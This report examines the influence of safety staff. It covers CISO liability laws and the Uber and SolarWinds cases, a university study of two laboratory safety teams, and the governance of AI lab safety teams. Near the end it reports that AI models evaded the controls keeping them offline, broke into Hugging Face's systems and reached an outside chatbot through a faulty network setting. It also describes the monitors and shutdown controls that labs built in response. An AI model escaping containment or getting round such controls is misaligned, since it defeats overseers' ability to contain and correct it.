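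A director who may have to answer for a decision has a selfish reason to ask the CISO whether the measures are good enough. But Article 20 doesn't mention a CISO, so directors could rely on outside consultants instead. Each country also writes the directive into its own law, so directors can face different risks in, for example, Germany and Spain.

| Law | Main duties | Who has the duties | What a CISO may gain |
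|---|---|---|---|
| New York regulation | Appoint a CISO, report to the board, certify compliance | The company, its CISO and its chief executive | A required post, a direct audience and a signature to withhold |
| SEC disclosure rule | Tell investors about incidents and oversight | The company | More influence during an incident |
| NIS2 | Approve and oversee security measures, take training | The board or its equivalent | Directors with a personal reason to listen |

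None of these laws makes a CISO liable just because hackers get in. The two best-known US cases against security chiefs were not based on that idea either.

### Joe Sullivan and the breach at Uber

The Sullivan case began with a breach at Uber in 2014, before he joined the company. A hacker found a login key in code publicly visible online and used it to download data about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began to investigate Uber's data security. Uber hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor who had worked on computer crime, as chief security officer in 2015. He gave the FTC a presentation, testified about Uber's use of encryption and supervised at least two of the company's official statements.

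In October 2016 hackers broke in by almost the same method and downloaded the names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people, according to *United States v. Sullivan* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that they also took the personal details of 57 million customers.

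Nobody at Uber told the FTC. Sullivan and some colleagues tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Sullivan helped draft the agreement, which described the theft as research under Uber's programme of rewards for reporting security flaws. He told Travis Kalanick, then chief executive, that the hackers had signed, but did not tell Uber's general counsel.

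He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it wasn't. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

Prosecutors charged Sullivan in 2020 with obstructing the FTC's investigation and with misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a serious crime and concealing it. A jury convicted him of both in 2022, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. The case was the first in which the government brought criminal charges against a corporate official over the handling of a hack, according to the Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney* (2024).

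Sullivan argued on appeal that the judge should have told the jury it could convict him for withholding information only if he had a duty to disclose it to the FTC. The appeals court did not decide whether he was right. It held that any mistake made no difference, because Uber did have such a duty. A jury that found Sullivan had deliberately withheld the information would also have found that he caused Uber to break that duty.

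He also argued that the agreement made the hackers' access legitimate, but the court held that Uber could not authorise a crime after it had happened. The court upheld his conviction in March 2025 and refused a rehearing that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

Sullivan's conviction gives other security chiefs a strong answer when an executive asks them to hide a breach from investigators, because they can say that doing so may be a crime. But it does little to help them get a bigger budget, because Sullivan could have avoided these charges by telling the FTC about the second breach, even if Uber's defences had stayed just as weak.

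Sullivan also had far more authority than most security chiefs. He had become Uber's deputy general counsel two months before the second breach, he could reach Kalanick, the chief executive, and his team could arrange a large payment. Some security professionals object that Sullivan alone went on trial, since prosecutors did not charge Kalanick. However, even if Kalanick knew that the hackers had signed a contract, that would not show he knew Uber was misleading the FTC.

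### Tim Brown and SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software called Orion that organisations use to manage their computer networks. In December 2020 it disclosed a huge attack in which hackers had hidden malicious code in Orion updates. The SEC sued the company and Tim Brown, its CISO, in October 2023. This was the SEC's first formal action against a CISO, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The case was civil, so Brown did not face prison, but the SEC wanted financial penalties and a ban on him serving as an officer or director.

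The SEC (2023) accused Brown and SolarWinds of defrauding investors by overstating the company's security practices and hiding known risks. It also alleged that Brown had helped the company break the law, and that he knew of weaknesses but failed to resolve them or, at times, "sufficiently raise them further within the company".

Much of the SEC's evidence came from warnings by the company's security staff. In a 2018 presentation shared with Brown, an engineer called the company's remote access setup "not very secure". Brown had written that the company's security left critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". The SEC contrasted these warnings with the company's public statements.

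Brown's lawyers replied that he had done his job and "did it well". In July 2024 a judge dismissed much of the case, but let the SEC pursue fraud claims over a security statement on the company's website. The two sides settled in principle in July 2025, and the SEC got a new enforcement director that September. On 20 November it dropped the case "with prejudice", which means it can't sue again over the same conduct. The law firm Freshfields infers, partly from the timing, that the SEC abandoned the settlement because its leadership had changed.

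No court decided whether Brown had misled investors. The SEC (2025) said it had dropped the case "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision as part of a wider change in enforcement priorities under the new administration. A later administration could change those priorities again, so other CISOs can't rely on the dismissal for lasting protection.

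Brown's career survived, and by 2026 he was a general partner and CISO in residence at Team8, a venture group, according to TechTarget. But he had spent two years facing a possible ban from senior posts at public companies, and a CISO considering a new job would weigh that as well as the outcome.

### Does liability bring authority or only blame?

Supporters of personal liability argue that it should raise a CISO's standing. A CISO who could be punished for a false statement will refuse to make one, so colleagues have to fix the problem or admit it. Liability also makes the job more like that of other senior officers, such as a chief financial officer who certifies the accounts.

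Legal duties strengthen a CISO's position most when the executive who controls the money is also at risk. In the New York example, the chief executive has to sign the same statement as the CISO, so the CISO's refusal to sign causes trouble for both of them. If only the CISO were liable, the chief executive could ignore the CISO's warning, save the money and let the CISO take the consequences.

A group of CISOs raised a similar objection in support of Brown. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that they told the court public filings are "not typically" a CISO's responsibility. They warned that using Brown's frank assessments against him would discourage other security staff from writing down what they thought, and that liability would worsen a shortage of cybersecurity professionals.

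These CISOs' point about frankness is plausible, although they had an obvious interest in the outcome. Pilots reported far fewer near-collisions once they risked prosecution. A CISO who expects to see an email quoted in a lawsuit may make a phone call instead. The board would then get a less frank report, and the next CISO would have no record of the problem.

Liability can also encourage CISOs to put warnings in writing. The SEC accused Brown of sometimes failing to raise problems far enough within the company, and the best defence against that is a document showing that the directors received the warning. CISOs are more likely to write one if regulators treat it as evidence that the writer acted properly.

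Whether a security chief is a scapegoat depends on what they controlled. Sullivan controlled what he told the FTC and his new chief executive, so his lack of power over other parts of Uber was no excuse. Brown's case was less clear. According to the SEC, he received a document in September 2020 with a warning that new security problems had "outstripped the capacity of Engineering teams to resolve". Punishing a security chief for such a backlog won't clear it if they can't hire more engineers or take existing ones off other work. But even a security chief with no budget can refuse to approve a false public statement.

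Holding CISOs liable for their own deception is therefore reasonable, but liability for unfixed flaws should fall on whoever can order and pay for the repairs. NIS2 comes closer to this than the SEC's case against Brown, because it puts the duty on the board. Reactor operators also bear personal responsibility, but their licences give them some power in return.

### Has the job become more attractive?

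There is little good evidence on how these laws and cases have affected CISOs' pay, authority or insurance. CISO Platform's *SEC Accountability and Its Impact on CISOs*, a webinar summary, reports one speaker's account of candidates who withdrew during interviews because they were uncomfortable with the personal risk. It adds that many CISOs now have a "seat at the table" but often lack indemnification, a company's promise to cover an executive's legal costs. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how many candidates withdrew or whether equally good people took the jobs.

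Even reliable pay figures could be misleading, because higher pay may only compensate a CISO for legal risk. Suppose a CISO sees a 1% chance each year of a legal case that would cost $2 million in fees and lost earnings. The average cost is $20,000 a year, so a company that offered no protection might have to raise the salary by at least that much to fill the job. A salary survey would record the higher pay even though the CISO had gained no influence. If the company promised to cover the legal costs instead, the job might become more attractive without any rise in pay.

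Access to the board can also be a misleading sign of a security chief's standing. The compliance-minded companies that McGraw and colleagues studied usually let their security chiefs attend board meetings but kept their budgets tight. The interviews for that study predate the 2023 rule changes in New York and at the SEC, so they can't show what effect those changes had.

NIS2 may eventually provide better evidence, because European countries wrote it into national law at different times. Researchers could compare how CISOs' reporting lines, budgets and turnover changed in countries that adopted it early and in those that adopted it late. They would also need to ask how often a CISO's objection delayed a product or changed a spending decision. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison yet.

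## Can safety staff gain influence without a veto?

New York's regulation lets a CISO withhold a signature, but many safety specialists can only give advice that others are free to ignore. Some researchers think this lack of power matters less than it seems, because people follow a specialist's advice mainly when the specialist is useful to them and often present. If so, a company that wants its safety staff to have more influence should look first at how those staff spend their time.

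The best evidence comes from a university where two safety teams with similar powers worked with the same scientists but got very different results.

### Two safety teams in the same laboratories

In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) studied two safety teams at a large research university in the eastern United States, given the pseudonym Eastern University. The health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and the biosafety officers oversaw biological materials such as viruses and toxins. Laboratories needed an internal licence to use either kind of material. Both teams helped scientists apply for licences, trained them and inspected their work. Most members of each team had a master's degree.

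Huising shadowed the teams five days a week for four months, then returned for several days a month over 22 months, and recorded 61 interviews. The comparison covers 71 laboratories that used both kinds of material, so the same scientists dealt with both teams.

The health physicists did the menial work themselves. They delivered supplies, collected radioactive waste, calibrated Geiger counters and checked each laboratory for contamination at least every two weeks. The biosafety officers concentrated on reviewing research plans and left the waste to contractors and the laboratories. They usually visited only for an annual inspection and training. These habits came from the people who founded the teams in 1949 and 1977. Other universities divide the work differently, so the materials did not require this division.

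After a government inspection in 1999, the university agreed to create a new system for managing safety rules, which gave managers a way to hear researchers' complaints. During the study, researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists, who settled all of them inside the laboratory. Of 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers. The managers made the officers write down their procedures and then handed much of the officers' oversight to the academic departments.

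### Why the scientists listened to one team

Both teams required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and researchers hated the rule. One said people in the lab would have to get up about 40 times a day. When a health physicist found a door open, he listened to the complaints, agreed that the rule was annoying and asked the researchers to follow it anyway. Over the next two days he kept looking in to check. His sympathy was believable because he struggled with the same doors when he brought in his own equipment.

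Once a year, the biosafety officers reprimanded researchers for leaving doors open. The complaints that followed went to managers, and the officers didn't hear them. Department staff asked which regulation required closed doors. No regulation did; the officers had based the rule on their professional judgement. The university dropped the rule and replaced the signs.

Regular visits also gave the health physicists information that the application forms did not contain. One with 40 years' experience watched for tense laboratories, where people were close to a discovery or about to publish, because that was when they made mistakes. The biosafety officers knew the published science well but could misjudge everyday problems. One gave a student the wrong answer about how to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material.

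The health physicists also did favours that had little to do with radiation. They lent a professor their laboratory during building work, and the most senior of them climbed into a vent room to change filthy filters. In return, scientists gave them information and were more willing to put up with their rules.

None of this made the health physicists' job prestigious. Researchers called them a "nuisance", and one professor introduced a health physicist to his laboratory as someone who had come "to tell you about some bullshit". The biosafety officers wore office clothes, followed the latest research and tried to deal with professors as equals, but they lost control of their work. Taking away safety engineers' menial tasks to raise their standing could therefore reduce their influence.

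Prejudice against safety work may be common in universities. In Physics Today's *Phil Broughton keeps laboratories safe* (2025), a laser safety officer at the University of California, Berkeley, says some research physicists don't regard safety work as real physics.

### What the university study leaves open

Huising measured complaints and control over work, not accidents. Before the new system, the two teams' different habits had not affected recorded accidents or failures. The health physicists may have made the laboratories safer, but the study doesn't show whether they did.

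Settling problems privately can also make patterns harder to see. A health physicist who found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin made the researchers remove it and arranged new training within a week, and managers never heard about it. The researchers avoided embarrassment and had less reason to hide the next mistake. But if ten laboratories made the same mistake, nobody outside the team would know that it kept happening.

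Both teams also had formal authority, since a laboratory couldn't use the materials without a licence. The health physicist at the open door could say that closing it was a condition of using radioactive material. Huising judged the two teams' legal mandates to be the same, but scientists may have taken the radiation rules more seriously because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed them. The study therefore shows how specialists who already have formal authority can get people to accept it, but it doesn't show that specialists can do without it.

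Frequent visits take little staff time, at least on this scale. Visiting a hundred laboratories every two weeks means 2,600 visits a year. At half an hour each, that is 1,300 hours, or less than one full-time job. It may be harder to persuade someone with a doctorate to spend those hours on routine tasks such as checking sinks.

### What security chiefs say gives them influence

Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 current or former CISOs in the United States between June and September 2023 for *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*. Half worked at technology companies and the rest in finance, healthcare and higher education. All had more than ten years' experience in security. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, found some participants through their own contacts.

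All 16 saw their job as helping the business meet its goals. "My job isn't to make us the most secure," one said. Another compared security to seat belts, which let cars go faster. One thought a company that scored five out of five for security was probably spending too much on it and might be holding back the business.

The security chiefs generally knew how to fix their companies' weaknesses, but the fixes could stop other people from working. For example, a company can block many attacks by restricting which programs employees may run and who may change a computer's settings, but network engineers sometimes need to run other programs or change settings to repair equipment. One chief imposed the restrictions and had the security team approve exceptions almost immediately, which put a heavy burden on the team. Another let employees request extra rights when they needed them, and a third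 decided the restrictions were not worth the trouble.

The chiefs rarely had direct authority over the engineering and IT teams whose help they needed, so they found other ways to get it:

- Some waited until another team was upgrading a system anyway and added the security work to that project.
- One offered a trade, in which employees who logged in with a physical security key no longer had to change their passwords regularly.
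- When colleagues feared that a new restriction would hamper engineers on emergency duty, one chief tested it with them, with a second engineer ready to step in.
- Several asked for things sparingly, so that colleagues would not accuse them of "crying wolf".

The last of these habits is risky. A chief with ten worries who raises only the three most serious will seem sensible, and colleagues will probably act on those three. But if one of the other seven leads to a breach, the directors may find that nobody warned them. The safety staff in the Columbia meetings were also quiet, and an outsider would have trouble telling their silence from good judgement.

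Some of these security chiefs relied on rules even when persuading executives to fund a project. They first cited any legal or contractual requirement the project would meet, because executives could not argue with that. Legal duties can therefore strengthen a security chief's position even if the chief never threatens to invoke them.

Ruth and colleagues interviewed only the chiefs, who may overestimate their own tact. Engineers who received these requests might describe them differently. The interviews also can't show whether the companies with the most persuasive chiefs suffered fewer breaches.

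### Safety professionals who have to persuade

Workplace safety staff are in a similar position. *Bureaucracy, influence and beliefs* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2017) reviews the research on their role and identifies 25 factors that shape it. It finds that safety professionals deal with colleagues in four ways: challenge, authority, influence and alliance. *Benefactor or burden* (Provan, Dekker and Rae, 2018) draws on interviews with safety professionals at an energy company. It describes people who are unsure whether they are advisers or instructors, and whether they belong to the team they advise.

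The Safety and Health Innovation Network's *Role of Occupational Health and Safety (OHS) Professionals* (2026), a review of research on the profession, reports that the safety professionals interviewed valued good relationships more than authority. They could cite the law to make a manager act, but believed that doing so would reduce their influence later. They also felt a moral duty to say when work was unsafe. A safety adviser may therefore have to choose between pressing a manager to act now and keeping influence over later decisions.

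Managers also seem to dislike arguments from rules. In Australian research that the Safety and Health Innovation Network summarises, managers rated reasoned argument as the most effective way for safety staff to persuade them, and citing regulations as one of the least effective. Safety staff also thought citing regulations worked poorly, but many still did it. The security chiefs' experience was different, perhaps because they were asking executives for money, and executives worry about penalties. A supervisor who has to change how a crew works may care more about whether the change makes sense.

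Persuading managers is difficult for safety staff who aren't in the meetings where decisions are made. In a French survey of safety professionals, 44% said they were excluded from management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management. Safety staff at a large French construction company got around this by building relationships with senior colleagues who could bring them into decisions about purchasing and design. They also used the company's buying power to influence its subcontractors. Subcontractors who want more contracts have a reason to listen to the company's safety advisers, even though the advisers can't give them orders.

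Routine work doesn't always bring influence. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative and social tasks and often could not say what a task was meant to achieve. Line managers' objectives took priority. The health physicists' chores saved scientists time, but a new safety form usually takes up a manager's time. Routine work probably earns goodwill only when it is done for someone who would otherwise have to do it themselves or go without.

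The usefulness of safety staff may also depend on their power. INSHPO, an international network of safety practitioners' organisations, reviewed the literature and found two construction studies that linked qualified in-house safety staff to fewer deaths and injuries. It also concluded that these staff add less value when they lack power and can't influence senior decision-makers. INSHPO represents the profession and has an interest in both findings, but the second is consistent with what happened at NASA and Los Alamos.

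Being useful and present seems to work best for small, frequent decisions, such as whether to close a door or which bin to use. None of these studies followed a dispute over anything as expensive as delaying a spacecraft launch. A scientist may put up with an annoying rule because a health physicist has helped them before, but a programme manager is unlikely to delay a launch for that reason. For decisions that expensive, safety staff probably still need someone with the power to say no.

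### Where to put the specialists

If influence depends partly on presence, it matters where safety specialists sit and who their boss is. A company can put them in a separate department, embed them in design teams, or make the designers responsible for safety themselves.

The best argument for a separate department is independence, which makes the specialist's advice harder for a project's leader to ignore. Hinze's 2002 study of US construction, which the Safety and Health Innovation Network cites, found a higher average accident rate on projects where the safety specialist reported to the site manager than on those where the specialist reported to a senior safety manager or head office. However, companies that set up a central safety office may also be more careful in other ways. The network found very little other evidence on which structure works best in construction.

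Separate safety departments tend to become isolated, as NASA's safety staff did before the Columbia accident. Eastern's biosafety officers were isolated too, although they worked on the same campus as the scientists. Staff in such departments can also start policing others. Andrew Hale, a safety researcher, warned in 1995 that when safety staff act as controllers, they may start assigning blame and managers may become evasive.

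Embedded specialists hear about a change while it is still an idea, and they learn which of the designers' objections are real. But they may be captured, meaning they come to protect the project manager's interests instead of the people at risk. This can happen without threats. A specialist who eats lunch with the team and shares its deadline may start to see the deadline as a good reason to accept a risk. In construction, capture can also reduce the specialist to an administrator who produces paperwork to show that the project followed the rules.

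Making designers responsible for safety puts the duty on the people who can change the design, and it worked well at Naval Reactors. Many safety professionals also prefer this principle. An international framework for the profession avoids the title "safety manager" so that line managers can't pass their responsibility to whoever holds that title.

This arrangement tends to fail through neglect when designers have other priorities and little help. Eastern's laboratories had to treat their own biological waste and put it out for collection. Researchers were confused about the rules, and some bins stood in the corridor for so long that students used them for ordinary rubbish. One of the CISOs described a rushed personnel application that sent out passwords in readable form. The company's process relied on the person in charge to involve the IT department, but that person didn't, and the security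 team found out only after the launch.

### Mixed arrangements

Many of the alternatives try to keep safety staff independent while placing them within projects, as Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld proposed for NASA. In a matrix structure, a specialist has two bosses. The project manager might direct the specialist's daily work while a central safety manager decides pay and promotion. The safety writer Rebbitt argued in 2013 that specialists are more willing to speak up under this arrangement than in a traditional hierarchy.

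Eastern's health physicists belonged to a central team that the departments paid for through the university's administration, so no professor set their pay, but they visited the laboratories every couple of weeks. Their example suggests that specialists don't need to be based in the design office if they have a regular reason to be there.

A second boss does little to help a specialist whose original boss still controls their career, as some of Boeing's approvers found. A company could test its own arrangement by asking who wrote each specialist's last appraisal, and whether that person would have suffered if the specialist had delayed the project. It could also move specialists between teams every few years to reduce the risk of capture, though with each move they would lose some of the local knowledge that made them useful.

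Designers can also keep the responsibility while specialists make it easier to carry out. The health physicist who found the contaminated needle told the laboratory's researchers to correct their own mistake, but he left them the bags and container they needed, along with his phone number.

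## What standing do safety staff have at AI labs?

Eastern University's health physicists gained influence partly by visiting the laboratories every two weeks. Many safety researchers at AI labs work even closer to the people they check, because both groups train and test the same models. Some of these researchers are famous in their field, and a few co-founded their companies. But the chief executive usually has the final say over releasing a model. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for reasons the two sides dispute.

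### Who counts as safety staff

At an AI lab, the nearest equivalent of a design engineer is a researcher who does capabilities work, meaning research and engineering that makes models more able. Safety staff fall into roughly four groups:

- Alignment researchers try to make models behave as their developers intend, even when nobody is watching.
- Evaluators measure what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
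- Misuse teams build filters that block dangerous requests, and look for the users who make them.
- Security engineers protect the lab's computers and especially the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

These jobs have begun to merge. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A security engineer at a lab now has to contain models as well as keep out intruders, and containing models requires some knowledge of alignment.

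### Safety work that improves the product

Safety and capabilities work overlap more at AI labs than safety and design work do in most older industries. Alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. The method became central to training ChatGPT, because a model that follows instructions is both easier to control and more useful.

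Evaluators need some of the same skills as capabilities researchers. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for dangerous capabilities, they test a version of the model that very rarely refuses requests, and give it the best supporting software available, to learn what a determined criminal might achieve. Better methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities may also draw out its useful ones.

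The overlap probably raises the standing of some safety staff. A researcher whose method makes a chatbot more helpful can show a benefit that is easier to see than a prevented accident. But the overlap also gives managers a reason to favour safety research that improves the next product over research on dangers that may appear only in much more capable models. Some critics argue that safety researchers should avoid the labs because their results help the companies build powerful models sooner. Researchers who stay can reply that the most capable models, and the computers needed to study them, are mostly inside the labs.

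### Who can stop a release

The main labs have published rules on who makes this decision. The table uses OpenAI's framework, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The companies revise these documents often, so some details may have changed.

| Lab | Who assesses the danger | Who decides | Who can review the decision |
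|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board, which can reverse it |
| Anthropic | Teams that test the model and its safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and an outside trust, which hear of it before release |
| Google DeepMind | Teams that write a safety case | A company governance body, such as a safety council | Presumably Google's senior executives |

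OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend a release, more tests or stronger safeguards, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can decide without it. Under OpenAI's framework, the group can't "filibuster". It therefore has less power to block a release than a Boeing approver, who can withhold a signature that the company needs. The chief executive or the named person also chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms, so a member who opposes a popular launch could lose their seat within a year.

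A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that one person is clearly accountable for the decision, and a committee can't block a product by failing to reach a conclusion. But leaders may see little reason to listen to the group, just as reactor crews saw little reason to listen to their shift technical advisors.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board provides a stronger check. It can demand reports and review decisions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it. But the committee members depend on what managers and safety staff tell them, because they don't run the tests themselves.

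At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the decision with the chief executive, so the post has more formal authority than OpenAI's advisory group. In 2024 the company gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Few people at the company could easily have ignored him, but he also had a large part in producing the models, so he was hardly an independent check on them.

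Google DeepMind's rules require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model has reached one of the company's danger thresholds, a governance body must judge the safety case adequate before general release. This gives the body a formal veto, but how much that helps safety staff depends on who sits on the body and whether it ever blocks a release.

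OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Its legal compliance document from that May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, still referred readers to the 2025 rules on who decides. The document also said that OpenAI would not deploy a model whose remaining risk was above an acceptable level, but the same leaders would presumably judge what was acceptable.

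### Reviews before each stage

A model can do harm while only employees are using it, so a safety review just before launch comes late. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and reviewers assess both the model and its safeguards.

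The move from research to staff use matters most for OpenAI's own security, because the model then leaves its isolated computers and can reach the internet, employees' Slack messages and the company's source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short of its standard. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board committee oversees the process.

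OpenAI also wants safety staff involved during training. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

Safety cases could raise the standing of the people who assess them, because the team that wants to continue training has to show that doing so is safe. NASA's engineers instead had to show that Columbia was unsafe. But OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Safety cases would also change little if the team that wanted to continue training wrote and approved them.

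### The delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their work in 2026. These delays are better evidence of safety staff's standing than written rules are, because the companies had to give something up.

OpenAI's first delay followed the attack on Hugging Face and signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave these as the two main concerns. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks. It also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

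The second began on 20 September, when a research model exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay came after a person had begun checking, so the new control will help only if the people on duty know they may use it and don't fear blame for a false alarm.

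In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights; the delay did not follow an accident. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

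Amodei announced two other restrictions. Anthropic will hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which gives everyone waiting for a launch a reason to care about the misuse team's progress. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait could give safety researchers time to study a model before their colleagues use it to build the next one.

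*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls the essay a step in the right direction but estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so a six-week delay to one training run doesn't set the whole company back by six weeks. The group thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress and probably an international agreement.

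Who ordered the delay matters more to the standing of safety staff than how long it lasted. Amodei described it as the company's own decision to hold itself to a higher standard. The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders will give up time for safety, as Microsoft's did in 2002, but not that an alignment researcher could have obtained the same delay if Amodei had disagreed.

### Who controls the checkers' careers

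Safety staff at the labs are employees, so their pay and promotion depend on the company they check. Because many also own shares in it, a delay they recommend can reduce their own wealth. Direct threats from managers may be rare, but a researcher with most of her savings in the company can feel pressure without one.

The reporting line can reduce some of this conflict. According to an OpenAI spokesperson cited in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the leaders of the company's work on cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement risks all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. A specialist in biological weapons therefore works under a safety executive, but that executive still works for the company's leadership, as NASA's safety chief did.

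Both companies have also given outsiders internal access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's but work for another organisation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in a similar trial. OpenAI published rules for the trial that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

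A lab manager can't give an outside evaluator a poor appraisal, but unless someone else guarantees access, the lab can decide what the evaluator sees and whether to invite the evaluator's organisation back. Embedded evaluators may also help internal safety staff, because a manager who dismisses an employee's warning may later have to explain why to an outsider who heard the same warning.

### What safety staff earn

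Senior safety staff at AI labs earn a great deal by the standards of other industries. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a salary of $555,000 a year, plus shares, for a head of preparedness to lead its work on catastrophic risks. The salary alone was about four times the median for US software developers.

Star researchers can earn much more. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, puts the pay of standout AI researchers at $5 million or more a year. This is a poor comparison with the OpenAI post, because the $5 million is a whole package and the OpenAI figure is only a base salary. Some of the star researchers may themselves work on safety.

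No lab appears to publish separate pay figures for safety and capabilities staff. Advertised salaries don't allow a comparison either, because they usually leave out the value of shares. Suppose two researchers each have a base salary of $350,000, but one also receives $200,000 in shares a year and the other $2 million. Their job advertisements would list the same salary, although one earns more than four times as much. We can therefore say that labs pay safety staff well, but not whether they pay them as well as colleagues of similar ability who build the models.

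### Computing power and the promise of 20%

Access to computing power is another sign of standing at an AI lab, because researchers can't run experiments without enough of it. It is also scarce, so safety experiments often use chip time that a capabilities team wanted.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. The team was to find ways of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. The promise did not cover computing power the company added later, so it was less generous than it sounded. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%.

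The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining staff to other teams. Leike wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received its 20%, citing people who knew about its requests. OpenAI said at the time that spreading the work across the company would help it meet its safety goals.

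OpenAI's new monitoring of its models adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin, which is separate from the earlier 20%. A job that needs 100 hours of chip time would need about 120 with its monitor. Accepting this overhead is a sign that OpenAI takes monitoring seriously, but it doesn't give alignment researchers any more chips for their own experiments.

Anthropic's statements are vaguer. Its chief executive wrote in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number there. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, wrote that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work.

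Moving good researchers into safety teams gives those teams more people and probably more friends elsewhere in the company. Such transfers are weaker evidence that the researchers wanted to move, since managers may have reassigned them.

Comparable staff numbers are also hard to find. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in 2024 that the number of people at the company working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one person's count, covers only one kind of safety work, and is more than two years old. The labs don't seem to publish regular totals, and any total would depend on whether it included people who split their time between making a model safer and making it more useful.

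### Departures and disbanded teams

Several safety researchers have explained publicly why they left OpenAI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI.

Others gave more mixed reasons. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. He wanted to publish more freely and be more independent, and he thought no lab was ready for such systems. OpenAI also broke up his team. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in his letter that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. He also worried about several other world crises, and did not accuse Anthropic of releasing a particular model unsafely.

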